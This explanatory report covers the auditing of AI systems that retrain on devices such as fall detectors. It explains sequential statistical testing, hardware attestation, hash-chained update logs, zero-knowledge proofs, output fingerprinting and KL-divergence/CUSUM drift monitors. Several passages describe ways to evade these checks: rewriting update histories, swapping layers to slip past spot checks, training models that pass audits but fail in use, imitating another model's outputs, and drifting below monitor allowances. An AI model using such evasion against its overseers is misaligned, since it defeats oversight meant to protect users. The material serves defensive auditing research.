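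A pass depends as much on the auditor's search as on the system. An auditor who never tests a detector on people in wheelchairs will pass one that fails only for them. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing group whenever one exists, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the permitted number of tests grows. They also prove that an auditor can't usefully conclude that a system has passed before completing the set number of tests, because the remaining tests might still find a failing group.

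The main experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated which ones a model would answer correctly. The pass mark was 85%. In the worst version, accuracy was between 25% and 40% on chemistry and at least 85% on the other subjects. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. An adaptive auditor without that knowledge used a small neural network to predict where the model would do badly. It found failures more often than auditors who spread their questions evenly or fixed their strategy in advance. These auditors often passed models that had a failing group.

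Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

About 20 observations are enough to draw a conclusion only when failures are frequent. If half the detectors in a group failed, the 1%-against-3% bet would reach a value of 20 after six or seven tests on average. With a 3% failure rate, it would take more than 200 tests.

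### Twenty configurations at once

The auditor could also run a separate e-process for each of the 20 configurations. With 20 balances, the chance that at least one reaches 20 by luck is much higher than 5%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the threshold by the number of balances, raising it from 20 to 400. Because the balance of a failing configuration grows exponentially, reaching 400 takes only about twice as many tests as reaching 20.

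*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares the correction with other ways to combine many streams of results. The auditor can average the balances, multiply them, or add half of the average to half of the product, which the paper calls the balanced test. The table applies these methods to 50 tests in each of the 20 configurations, using the 1%-against-3% bet.

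| Measure | Threshold | Seven failures in one configuration, none elsewhere | Two failures in every configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest balance | 400 | 909 | 3.4 |
| Average | 20 | 46 | 3.4 |
| Product | 20 | 0.000003 | 38 billion |
| Half average, half product | 20 | 23 | 19 billion |

The product equals a single e-process for all 1,000 results. It misses the one bad configuration because 950 passes elsewhere outweigh seven failures. The largest balance and the average miss the widespread problem, since two failures in 50 are weak evidence on their own. Only the balanced test detects both. If configurations fail together, the average stays valid, but the product can exaggerate the evidence when the auditor tests them at the same time.

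Bharti and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 250 streams and found the same pattern. When 1% of the streams were bad, the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as the average. When 75% were bad, the product and the balanced test needed about 50 steps or fewer, and the other two took longer. They also tested a medical image classifier on ten kinds of image. For eight of them, its predictions were off by an average of at least 5 percentage points, and the product and the balanced test detected this fastest.

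### How much of the output the auditor can see

A fall detector could report only whether it would have raised the alarm, or also how confident it was. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied how much such extra information helps an auditor. Their auditor checked whether models that predict income treated men and women alike, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points. It saw the models' decisions, the probabilities behind them, or the logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities). Each audit stopped when it reached a verdict, had used 4,000 queries or ran out of cases.

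On one dataset, where a model's approval rates differed by 9.2 points, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries with decisions alone and 708 with logits. On the other, where the gap was 17.2 points, the averages were 191 and 77. But when the auditor compared only people who really had high incomes, the audit with logits was often inconclusive for models that the auditor could usually pass using decisions alone. Audits of logits also measure a gap in scores, which is not quite the same as the gap in decisions that a rule would limit.

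When the gap was near the limit, stopping early made the audit less likely to reach the right verdict. For the 9.2-point gap, the sequential audit reached the right verdict in 75% of 20 runs, while an audit with a fixed sample of 4,000 did so in every run. For a 7.5-point gap among people with high incomes, the sequential audit was right in 20% of runs and the fixed-sample audit in 100%. Nearly all of the sequential audit's failures were inconclusive results rather than wrong verdicts.

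Pitsiorlas and colleagues' method compares the best-fitting rates on each side of the permitted gap, but it chooses those rates after seeing the same results it uses as evidence, which is like betting after the race. The average balance can therefore exceed 1 even if the model complies, and they don't claim an exact limit on false alarms. Zhou and colleagues also adjust their bets as they learn, but they set each bet using only earlier results, which preserves the 1/a bound.

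### When the model adapts during the audit

None of these experiments followed a model that learned during the audit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the models as fixed, Bharti and colleagues assume that each stream keeps the same distribution, and Zhou and colleagues assume that each group's average score stays the same. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) also estimated a fixed quantity, the share of wrong labels among 33,403 wildlife records. Their method gives a range that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops, and it reached a precision of 2 percentage points after a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. When the detectors in a fleet keep learning, the share that fail can change between the first test and the last, so there may be no single number to estimate.

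Learning during the audit weakens some of these conclusions more than others. The limit on false alarms would still hold if every group stayed above the pass mark at every test. A pass would be less reliable, because a group could start to fail after the auditor had finished checking it. A fairness audit would combine results from different versions of the model. If the gap between groups were 10 points in the first half of the audit and zero in the second, the auditor would measure a gap of about 5 points, which neither version had.

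Tests for whether anything has changed are the most fragile. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) studied forecasting models with fixed weights and small adapters that learned at every step, a design much like the fall detector's. An e-process-style monitor tracked the forecasting errors and raised an alarm if new errors no longer looked like earlier ones. Its guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. All 135 runs on real data raised an alarm, whereas at most about seven should have if the errors had been exchangeable.

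The real data might have contained genuine changes, so Han and Qu repeated the experiment on artificial data that had none. The monitor still raised an alarm in all 60 runs. When they gave it exchangeable scores instead of the learning system's own, it raised an alarm in at most one run in 60. Learning was therefore enough to cause false alarms, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the system caused them. Change-point methods did no better and raised alarms in all 135 runs on real data, even with a threshold of 100,000.

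The alarms also did harm because the system reacted to each one by learning faster and partly resetting its adapter. At one point in the weather data, this made a model's error 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. An auditor who tests randomly chosen detectors against a fixed pass mark avoids the main problem, because the null hypothesis then allows the detectors to change as long as few enough of them fail.

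A program can count missed falls, but a home assistant's spoken answers may need a judge, and that judge can change too. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The product can't affect those answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, a second e-process on the fixed answers identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

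Another approach is to validate each new version before it goes into use. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) does this for AI systems that analyse data, such as the results of drug trials. A validator runs each update on simulated data for which any positive finding would be wrong, and accepts the update only if it can show that these false positives are rare enough. The method divides the risk of accepting a bad version among all the updates, so the total stays within a set limit over the system's lifetime.

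For one fall detector with 365 updates a year, dividing a 5% risk evenly would leave about 0.014% for each night. Suppose an adapter had to show a miss rate below 10% by detecting every fall in a random set of recordings. A single validation at 5% would take 29 recordings, and each nightly one would take 85. The recordings would have to be new each night, because the device would otherwise select adapters that happened to do well on the old ones, so the test would use about 31,000 a year. An adapter that missed 6% of falls, as the audited version did, would nearly always fail this nightly test. A practical test would have to allow some misses, which would require even more recordings.

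## Attestation: proving what a device is running

An auditor who tests a fall detector remotely has to assume that neither the maker nor the wearer has replaced its model. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about the software or model it is running. A remote party can check this statement, which gives the auditor evidence for part of that assumption. Attestation suits software that changes only when the maker releases a new version, and is much harder for a model that retrains every night.

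### The exchange between device and auditor

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the roles involved in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the fall-detector fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | A detector |
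| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The manufacturer of the chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that a sound device should report | The maker, or a laboratory that has audited the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values | The auditor's server |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A regulator or a care home |

A typical exchange has five steps:

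1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a protected part of the chip and certifies the public key that matches it.
2. When the detector starts, a small program in permanent memory calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the next program before running it. Engineers call a hash used in this way a measurement. Each program then measures the one after it, up to the runtime and the model.
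3. The auditor's server sends the detector a random number that it has never used before.
4. The protected part of the chip signs the measurements together with this number, and the detector sends them back.
5. The server checks the signature and the number, then looks for the measurements on its list of accepted values.

The random number stops a detector from reusing a reply it recorded last month, before someone changed its software. Each program measures the next one, because an altered program that measured itself could report the hash of the original. No other program measures the first one, so makers put it in memory that is very hard to change, and the verifier relies on the endorser to vouch for it.

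A valid attestation reply shows that software with a particular hash started on genuine hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". The hash is evidence of good software only if someone has audited the source code and can compile it into a file with the same hash. Otherwise the auditor knows that every detector runs the same program, but not what the program does.

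The verifier's list must also be current. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names this as one condition for strong evidence, along with sound protected hardware and a trustworthy hardware vendor. If the maker fixed a fault and the auditor forgot to update the list, the server would reject every repaired detector and keep accepting the faulty ones.

### Why no list can cover a fleet that learns

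The list of accepted values is short for software that changes only with releases. If the maker supports three releases on each of its 20 configurations, the auditor needs 60 sets. But the detectors also produce 100,000 new adapters every night, each with its own hash, and all of them may be legitimate. Nobody can list these hashes in advance, because they depend on how the wearers moved that day.

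The auditor can't accept hashes that are close to an approved one either. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, changed the weights of a small simulated model by about 0.01, and roughly half of the bits in the final hash changed. The verifier therefore can't use the hash to tell a harmless update from a completely different model. If the maker added each new hash to the list after the detector reported it, the verifier would accept anything a detector reported.

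An auditor can get around this by attesting only the parts that learning doesn't change, keeping a verifiable record of every update, or attesting a test result instead of the adapter.

### Checking the parts that stay fixed

The fall detector's base model, runtime, training program and the program that tests each new adapter change only with a release, so the auditor can list their hashes. If the approved software loads only adapters that missed at most 20 of the 200 recorded falls in testing, a valid reply is evidence that the current adapter meets the limit in the change plan, even if the auditor doesn't know the adapter's hash.

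This works only if the approved software stays in control after the detector starts. *VERIFIABLEFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a measurement taken at the start shows only that training began from a known state. In federated learning, for example, a participant could skip a data-cleaning step in one round, and the initial measurement would not reveal it. Likewise, if the detector's training program read its data from ordinary storage, someone could replace the recordings of the wearer's movements with others without changing any hash on the list.

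The auditor would have more assurance if the model ran inside a trusted execution environment, but on many devices it would not fit. Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones, typically reserves only tens of megabytes for protected programs. One of Apple's 160-megabyte adapters would be too large, even without its base model.

In *GUARANTEE*, Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) tried a newer Arm design that removes this limit. It lets a device create protected virtual machines, called realms, that can use as much memory as the device can spare. In their system, GuaranTEE, a realm must attest its state before it receives the model. The maker sends the model only if the attestation is satisfactory, and can ask for a new one before sending an update.

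No chip with this design was available at the time, so Siby and colleagues used Arm's simulator. A 16-megabyte image classifier needed 222 million instructions per image in an ordinary virtual machine and 362 million in a realm, about 1.6 times as many. Starting the realm took nearly 27 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator counts instructions correctly but does not predict running time. It also lacked the component that signs statements about the hardware, so they could not implement the attestation step. Their results give a rough estimate of how many extra instructions it takes to protect a model, but don't show that attestation works.

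*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves a language model in ordinary memory and checks it from the protected part. Before delivery, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer turns certain secret inputs into a secret pattern of bits. While the model is in use, a protected program selects a few layers at random after every 100 tokens and checks that they still produce their patterns. If any bit is wrong, the program blocks the model.

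Because each check covers only some layers, an attacker who replaces a few of them may escape. The probability is:

P(escape) = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

M is the number of layers, t is the number the attacker replaced, k is the number examined in each check, and r is the number of checks. C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the M layers. In a model with 36 layers, an attacker who replaced four would escape one check of four layers 61% of the time, but ten such checks only 0.7% of the time. An attacker who replaced a single layer would escape ten checks 31% of the time. The system therefore also monitors the model's memory for changes.

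AttestLLM made models of 1 to 15 billion parameters 8 to 9% slower on an Arm board running Android, while running them entirely in protected memory made them 473 to 626% slower. These measurements are better evidence for real devices than a simulation would be. However, the system treats all learning as tampering. Every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model failed the check after fine-tuning. The system also blocks added adapters, so a device could not use an adapter it had trained itself.

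This reflects AttestLLM's purpose, which is to protect the manufacturer's property from resellers and others who might install a different model. Much of the field has similar priorities. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with threats to intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the papers on attacks. An auditor may need protection from the manufacturer, but AttestLLM offers little, because the manufacturer chooses the secret patterns and could put them into any model.

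### Linking each state to the one before

Instead of approving each adapter, an auditor could require a record of how the device arrived at it. Nagaraj proposes a chain of hashes:

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

W₀ is the model at its initial validation, and Wₜ is the model after update t. Bₜ is the batch of data used for that update, and ‖ means that the device joins the items before calculating the hash. For the fall detector, Wₜ would be the adapter on a given morning and Bₜ the previous day's movements. Nagaraj would also store the time and a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

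Since every entry includes the one before it, changing an old state alters every entry from that point on. When Nagaraj altered the third state in a chain of ten updates, entries 3 to 10 all changed. An auditor who holds the latest entry can therefore check whether anyone has changed the history that led to it.

For this to work, the auditor has to collect entries regularly. A maker that kept the whole chain could invent a better history and recompute every hash, and the new chain would be as consistent as the original. If the auditor received an entry every night, the maker could rewrite only what had happened since the last one.

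The chain does not show that training on Bₜ turned Wₜ₋₁ into Wₜ, because the formula accepts any weights. A maker could enter an adapter that it had trained elsewhere, or keep a valid record of one adapter while the detector used another. The chain also does not measure quality, so a detector that got worse every night would still have a valid record.

To check a chain, someone also has to keep what went into it. If each adapter were 1 megabyte, a year's worth would take up 365 megabytes per detector and 36.5 terabytes for the fleet. A modified formula could use a hash of each adapter instead of the adapter itself. The detector would then need to store only two 32-byte hashes a night, or about 23 kilobytes a year, but nobody could test the old adapters later. Similarly, hashing the movements keeps them private, but once the detector deletes the recordings, nobody can find out what they contained.

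Protected hardware can supply some of the missing evidence. Nagaraj suggests running both training and everyday use inside a trusted execution environment that signs a statement about each update:

Aₜ = Sign(Hash(Wₜ₋₁), Hash(ΔWₜ), Hash(Bₜ))

ΔWₜ is the change to the weights. The signature ties this change to the starting weights and the data. If the auditor has also approved the training program, the signature is evidence that this program made the change. Nagaraj's numerical studies do not test this part of the proposal.

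Guo and colleagues built VerifiableFL, a working system for federated learning based on a similar principle. It divides the work into steps such as cleaning data, training locally and merging the results. Each step runs in a protected environment that signs a record containing hashes of the input, code and output. An auditor can link each step's output to the next step's input and so trace the final model back to the data. If a participant skipped cleaning, the auditor would find no record of that step.

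With such records, an auditor checking a fall detector would not need a list of accepted adapters. The auditor could accept any adapter whose records led back to the factory version without a gap, as long as every step used an approved program. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, VerifiableFL added less than 10% to the training time of an image classifier and two language models. Guo and colleagues did not test it on phones, which have less memory and usually different protected hardware. Their approach also shows only how a model was produced, so an approved program that trains on a wearer's unusual movements could still produce a poor detector.

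### Attesting a test result

The auditor of the fall detectors mainly wants to know whether each one misses too many falls. Property attestation lets the auditor check this directly. A program inside protected hardware measures a property of the model, such as its accuracy, and the hardware signs the result.

Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* explains how two attestation systems work. One of them, Laminator (Duddu et al., 2025), handles small models such as image classifiers. To attest to a test score, it signs a statement that covers the model, the test data and the score. A third party can later check the statement without seeing the model or the data.

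On a fall detector, the protected program would play the 200 recordings to the current adapter and sign a statement such as "the adapter with this hash missed 14 falls". The auditor's server would check the hashes of the program and the recordings, then compare the 14 misses with the limit of 20. The adapter, which might reveal information about the wearer, could stay on the device. This would largely solve a problem with the change plan, under which a regulator must trust a test it cannot watch.

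Attestation adds little time if the hardware can run the test at all. Laminator added at most 0.35% to testing time and 0.32% to training time. A later system, PAL*M, does the same for language models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. It added 0.09 to 1.35% to fine-tuning time and 0.12 to 10.11% to testing time.

The higher figures come from datasets that stay on an ordinary disk outside the protected area. Someone could change such a dataset after the program checks it but before the program uses it. PAL*M therefore adds each item to a running hash as it reads it, and the final hash is the same whatever order the items are read in. The fall recordings are small enough for a detector to copy all of them into protected memory first.

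Both systems ran on server hardware. Laminator used Intel's protected processor environment, and PAL*M used a newer Intel version and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor for data centres. The percentages therefore show that signing adds little to the work of a test, but they don't show that a wearable could run the test in its own protected memory.

### What a valid reply leaves open

A fall detector can send a valid attestation reply and still fail its wearer. In GuaranTEE, the input data and the model's answers pass through ordinary memory, where an attacker could change them. The same weakness in such a detector would let other software alter the sensor readings before they reached the model, or cancel the alarm afterwards. Nagaraj warns that a company could similarly run an attested model and then change its answers outside the protected area, while every signature remained valid.

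The signed result can also become outdated. If the wearer raised the alarm threshold a few hours after the test, the result would still be genuine but would no longer describe the device. To reduce this problem, the auditor could have the protected part sign the hash of the adapter and the threshold each time the detector loads them, and compare these values with the ones from the test.

Attestation depends on hardware that attackers can sometimes defeat. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that numerous studies have bypassed its isolation. Nagaraj therefore treats attestation and behavioural tests as complements, and an auditor could also inspect some of the devices.

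### Proofs that need no protected hardware

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a maker could prove to an auditor that a committed model missed 14 of 200 falls without revealing anything else about the model. The proof's security comes from mathematics, so extracting a key from the device would not help anyone forge it.

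The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Asokan cites two papers from 2024 in which a proof took about 13 minutes for a language model's answer and about 15 minutes for one training step. If a detector's nightly training had 100 steps, proving them at that rate would take 25 hours. A small adapter might need much less time, and newer methods may be faster, but proofs take much longer than hardware attestation.

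| Method | What the evidence covers | Reported cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuaranTEE | A model running in protected memory | 63% more instructions per image | Arm simulator, without the attestation step |
| AttestLLM | A language model that still has the maker's secret patterns | 8 to 9% more time per token | Arm board running Android |
| VerifiableFL | The data and code used in each training step | Under 10% more training time | Azure cloud |
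| Laminator | A small model's test score | Up to 0.35% more testing time | Intel processor |
| PAL*M | A language model's test score | 0.12 to 10.11% more testing time | Intel processor and Nvidia H100 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A language model's answer | About 13 minutes | Research published in 2024 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One step of training | About 15 minutes | Research published in 2024 |

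The percentages have different baselines, so the table supports only a broad comparison. Signing a hash takes about the same time regardless of how long the preceding calculation took, but a zero-knowledge proof has to cover the calculation itself, so it adds much more overhead. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attested properties as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, whose overhead it calls prohibitive.

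A correct proof can also give false reassurance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines cryptographic schemes that certify properties such as accuracy and fairness. Many of these schemes prove how a model behaves on the audit data but guarantee nothing about new data of the same kind. The paper shows that a provider can exploit this gap by training a model that passes the audit but performs badly in use. It also proposes stricter security requirements and a general design for protocols that meet them.

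An attested test score has the same gap, because the hardware signs only the results on particular recordings. Drawing the recordings from a secret pool after each detector has sent its adapter's hash would help, but the maker could still prepare for recordings it saw in earlier rounds.

### Phones, microcontrollers and large fleets

Some devices in a fleet may not support attestation. Phones usually have protected hardware for storing keys and checking fingerprints or faces, but the maker of an app can't necessarily run its own programs there. Siby and colleagues explain that TrustZone was designed mainly for services from the device's manufacturer, and that vendors often restrict what other developers may install. A company that sold fall detection as an app might therefore need the cooperation of every phone manufacturer whose devices it supported.

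Small wearables and sensors often run on microcontrollers, which are simple chips with little memory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found several strong protections, including a common method of encrypting connections, too demanding for machine learning on these chips, but found secure boot still practical. A device with secure boot checks the maker's signature on its software and won't start software without a valid one.

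Secure boot makes it harder for a wearer or a thief to install different software, but it provides no signed reply for an auditor to check. It also does not protect against a dishonest maker, which can sign any software. The maker has not signed a new adapter, so the signed software determines whether to load it, and the auditor has to rely on that software to apply the right test.

If 30,000 of the 100,000 fall detectors had no protected hardware, 30% of the fleet would remain unexamined even if every other detector sent a valid reply. Since devices of the same model usually have the same chip, the unexamined detectors could include every device in some configurations, and the auditor would have no signed evidence about those configurations.

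Some devices could attest through a neighbour. Birkholz and colleagues describe a composite device, such as a large network router with several modules. Each module produces evidence about itself, but only the main module can communicate with the verifier. The main module collects the others' evidence and passes it on, along with evidence about how the whole router is assembled. A group of routers can work the same way through one main router.

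A care home with ten fall detectors could use a hub in this role. If each detector had its own protected key, the hub could withhold a reply but not forge one. The hub would have to pass the auditor's random number to every detector, because otherwise it could resend last week's replies. If the detectors had no protected keys, the auditor would have to trust the hub's report, and someone who took control of the hub could make it report ten healthy detectors that did not exist.

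Grouping would be more useful for reaching detectors that lack their own internet connection than for reducing data, because at 5 kilobytes per reply the whole fleet would send only about half a gigabyte a night. The verifier would still need a separate result for each detector, since a single pass for a group could hide one bad adapter among nine good ones.

### Recognising a model by its answers

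Without protected hardware, an auditor can try to identify a model from its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for checking companies that resell access to other companies' language models, using only the text they return. A reseller might advertise one model but send some or all requests to a cheaper one.

The auditor asks the model for random digits, coin flips or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as choosing one digit too often. Before the audit, the auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell the models apart. A small pilot shows how many questions the audit will need.

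If the reseller uses the cheaper model for only some requests, the auditor can estimate its share from how often unusual answers appear:

estimated share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the proportion of unusual answers from the reseller, a from the genuine model and q from the substitute. If the genuine model gave unusual answers 2% of the time, the substitute 60% and the reseller 19.4%, the substitute would be handling about 30% of the requests.

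IRIS scored 0.99 at distinguishing models within one family, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On commercial models that were different enough to test, it detected a substitute with a 30% share in 85% of cases on average, and it raised false alarms in 1.7%. For previously seen substitutes, it estimated the share to within 4 percentage points.

Another result suggests the method would be hard to use on a varied fleet. IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers offering the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in numerical precision and in the software that ran the models. Phones running the correct model differ in the same ways, so an auditor would need a trusted reference for every configuration. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which a weaker model learned to pass this kind of audit by imitating a stronger model's answers.

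On-device adaptation would make identification harder still. After six months of learning from its owner, a home assistant might no longer choose random digits the way the factory model does, and the auditor could mistake the change for a substituted model. IRIS would be more useful for checking whether the assistant still had its maker's base model, but the auditor would first need to collect answers from many legitimately adapted copies. The researchers tested IRIS on cloud services and did not try this.

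The method would not transfer directly to a fall detector, which doesn't produce text. An auditor could instead feed the detector artificial movement data and record its confidence score for a fall each time. But the nightly adapter is meant to change those scores, and if the detector reported only whether it would raise the alarm, the auditor would have very little to compare.

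## Monitoring behaviour on the device and reporting it privately

An attested test result describes a fall detector at the moment of the test, and the detector may retrain that same night. Until the next test, the device can run a local monitor, a program that measures how the AI system behaves and reports or acts on what it finds. The monitor has to use little computing power because it runs on every device after every update. Its reports concern people's health and habits, so they should reveal as little as possible about any one person.

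Nagaraj, whose chain of hashes records a model's updates, also describes how such a monitor could work. After an update, the monitor runs the new model on a fixed set of inputs and calculates how much the outputs have changed. It adds the result to a running total and writes a log entry when the total has grown enough. If the model starts to change faster than usual, the monitor raises an alarm.

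### Turning a change in behaviour into a number

The reference set consists of the fixed inputs and the audited model's outputs for them. Nagaraj proposes that the maker and the validator agree on it at the first validation and hold it jointly. For the fall detector, it could be the 200 recorded falls, each stored with the fall probability the audited version gave it.

Nagaraj measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

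D = Σᵢ Σ_y p(y|xᵢ) × ln[p(y|xᵢ) / q(y|xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is an input, y is a possible answer, p is the old model's probability for that answer and q is the new model's. For each answer, the monitor divides the old probability by the new one, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by the old probability. It then adds the results for all answers and inputs. The total is zero only if both models give the same probabilities for every input in the set.

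Suppose the audited detector gave one recording a 90% chance of being a fall and the new version gives it 80%. The divergence for that recording is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.037. If the new version gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.226, so a shift three times as large has about six times the divergence.

If the alarm sounds at 50%, a count of missed falls would reveal neither change, because both versions still detect the fall. The KL divergence can therefore give an earlier warning. But it can't replace the count, since a drop from 51% to 49% stops the alarm from sounding and produces a divergence of only 0.0008. The divergence also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. A rise from 60% to 90% on a real fall is an improvement, yet its divergence is 0.311, higher than for a drop from 90% to 60%.

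### Equal changes in weights, unequal changes in behaviour

Nagaraj used a simulation to test how well the size of a weight change predicts its effect on behaviour. The model was a simple classifier with 24 weights and three possible answers, and the reference set had 80 inputs. Starting from the same weights each time, Nagaraj made one change along the gradient, the direction in which the training error changed fastest, and another at right angles to it.

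| Size of the weight change | KL divergence at right angles to the gradient | KL divergence along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 |
| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 |

Changes of equal size differed by a factor of about 2.3 in their effect on behaviour. Nagaraj cautions that this factor depends on the starting weights, the inputs and the chosen directions. It could be very different for an adapter with millions of weights.

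### Why small steps do not add up to a distance

In the same results, a weight change ten times as large produces about 100 times the KL divergence, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Adding up nightly divergences can therefore badly understate how far a model has moved.

Suppose a model takes ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction, at right angles to the gradient. If each step adds about 0.0085, as the first does, the total is 0.085. But the model has moved by 1.0, and comparing it directly with its starting point gives 0.837, about ten times that total.

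The total can also be far too high. If a detector moved by 0.1 one night and back the next, and kept doing so for a year, its total would reach about 3.1, although its divergence from the audited version would never exceed about 0.0085. Nagaraj therefore treats the running total as a measure of how active a model has been, and warns that it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the distance from the validated model.

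An auditor can measure that distance by having the device compare each new version's outputs directly with those stored in the reference set. The nightly comparison is necessary only for measuring how quickly the model is changing.

### Logging only when enough has changed

Sending a record after every update would be wasteful if most updates change very little. Under Nagaraj's event-driven logging, the monitor writes an entry only when the running total has grown by more than a set amount since the previous entry. Each entry contains the total, the time and the latest link in the hash chain.

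Nagaraj simulated three models over 500 updates with a threshold of 0.005. The model that did not learn produced no entries. A slow learner produced 29, an average of one every 16.9 updates, and a fast learner produced 128, an average of one every 3.9. The fast learner had ten times the slow learner's learning rate but produced only 4.4 times as many entries. Nagaraj doesn't draw a general rule from these three models, which also differed in how much random noise their updates contained.

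If every fall detector behaved like the slow learner and updated once a night, the fleet would send about 2.2 million entries a year instead of 36.5 million. The auditor could also tell from the frequency of entries which devices were learning fastest, though a detector whose behaviour kept shifting back and forth would log as often as one moving steadily away from its audited behaviour.

Sending fewer messages in this way makes silence ambiguous. A detector that sends nothing for three months may have stopped learning, but it may also be in a drawer or have a broken monitor. A short weekly message confirming that the monitor is running would let auditors tell these cases apart with little overhead.

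### Raising an alarm with CUSUM

To detect a model that has begun to change unusually fast, Nagaraj uses CUSUM, the change-point method that an auditor can also apply to test results from a whole fleet. This version adds up divergences instead of multiplying likelihood ratios:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

The score C starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. The term δₜ is the KL divergence between the versions before and after update t, and κ is an allowance for normal learning. As in the earlier version, periods of little change do not offset later changes.

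Suppose the allowance is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.01. Over five nights the divergences are 0.001, 0.003, 0.006, 0.005 and 0.006. The score after each night is 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.008 and 0.012, so the monitor raises an alarm on the fifth night, although no single night's divergence exceeded 0.006.

In the simulation, Nagaraj set the allowance so that 95% of normal updates stayed below it. The monitor raised no false alarms in 150 normal runs of 5,000 updates each. In other runs, Nagaraj added a hidden drift from the 50th update onwards. The monitor detected a drift of 0.02 per update after 7 updates, a drift of 0.05 after 1 update, and a drift of 0.10 immediately.

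These changes were easy to detect. If the drift affected behaviour as strongly as a move along the gradient did in the earlier experiment, even the smallest drift changed behaviour by about 16 times the allowance at every update. The simulation had only 24 weights, and Nagaraj specified both the normal learning and the drift. The results confirm that the method works as the mathematics predicts under those conditions, but they are not evidence about phones or wearables.

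Mathematicians have proved that CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof applies when the method adds up logarithms of likelihood ratios. Nagaraj notes that raw KL divergences meet this condition only in special cases.

The monitor can miss a slow drift entirely. If a detector moved in one direction every night by slightly less than the allowance, its score would stay at 0. After 30 nights it would be 30 times as far from the audited version as after one night, and its divergence from that version would be roughly 900 times as large. The monitor therefore also needs a limit on how far the detector's outputs can diverge from the audited outputs.

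### Four hundred false alarms a day

Nagaraj suggests a threshold at which a healthy model raises a false alarm once every 250 business days on average, or about once a year. A bank that runs a single model could tolerate that. But if each of 100,000 fall detectors raised one false alarm every 250 days, the fleet would produce 400 a day.

If 0.5% of the detectors stopped behaving as audited each week, about 71 would do so on an average day. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only 15% of the day's 471 alarms would be genuine, and some of those would come from detectors that had improved.

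For the fleet to have only one false alarm a day, each detector would have to average 100,000 days, or 274 years, between false alarms. In the likelihood-ratio form of CUSUM, the score grows exponentially after a change, so raising the guaranteed interval from 250 days to 100,000 only about doubles the delay before detection. Nagaraj's 750,000 normal updates without a false alarm suggest that an interval this long is possible, at least when all the models learn in the same simulated way.

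Wearers vary more, so an allowance that suits someone with a fixed routine might trigger constant alarms for someone who plays tennis on some days and rests on others. The maker could set a separate allowance for each detector, but if a detector had already begun to drift during the weeks used to set its allowance, the monitor would count that drift as normal.

The auditor can also look at the number of alarms instead of following up each one. If alarms are independent, a fleet that averages 400 a day will usually stay between 360 and 440. The smallest configuration, with 2,000 devices, would average eight a day. Thirty in one night would be very unlikely by chance, and would be especially suspicious just after a software update. However, alarms can also rise together for harmless reasons, such as a public holiday when most wearers change their routine.

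### Finding a common cause across many phones

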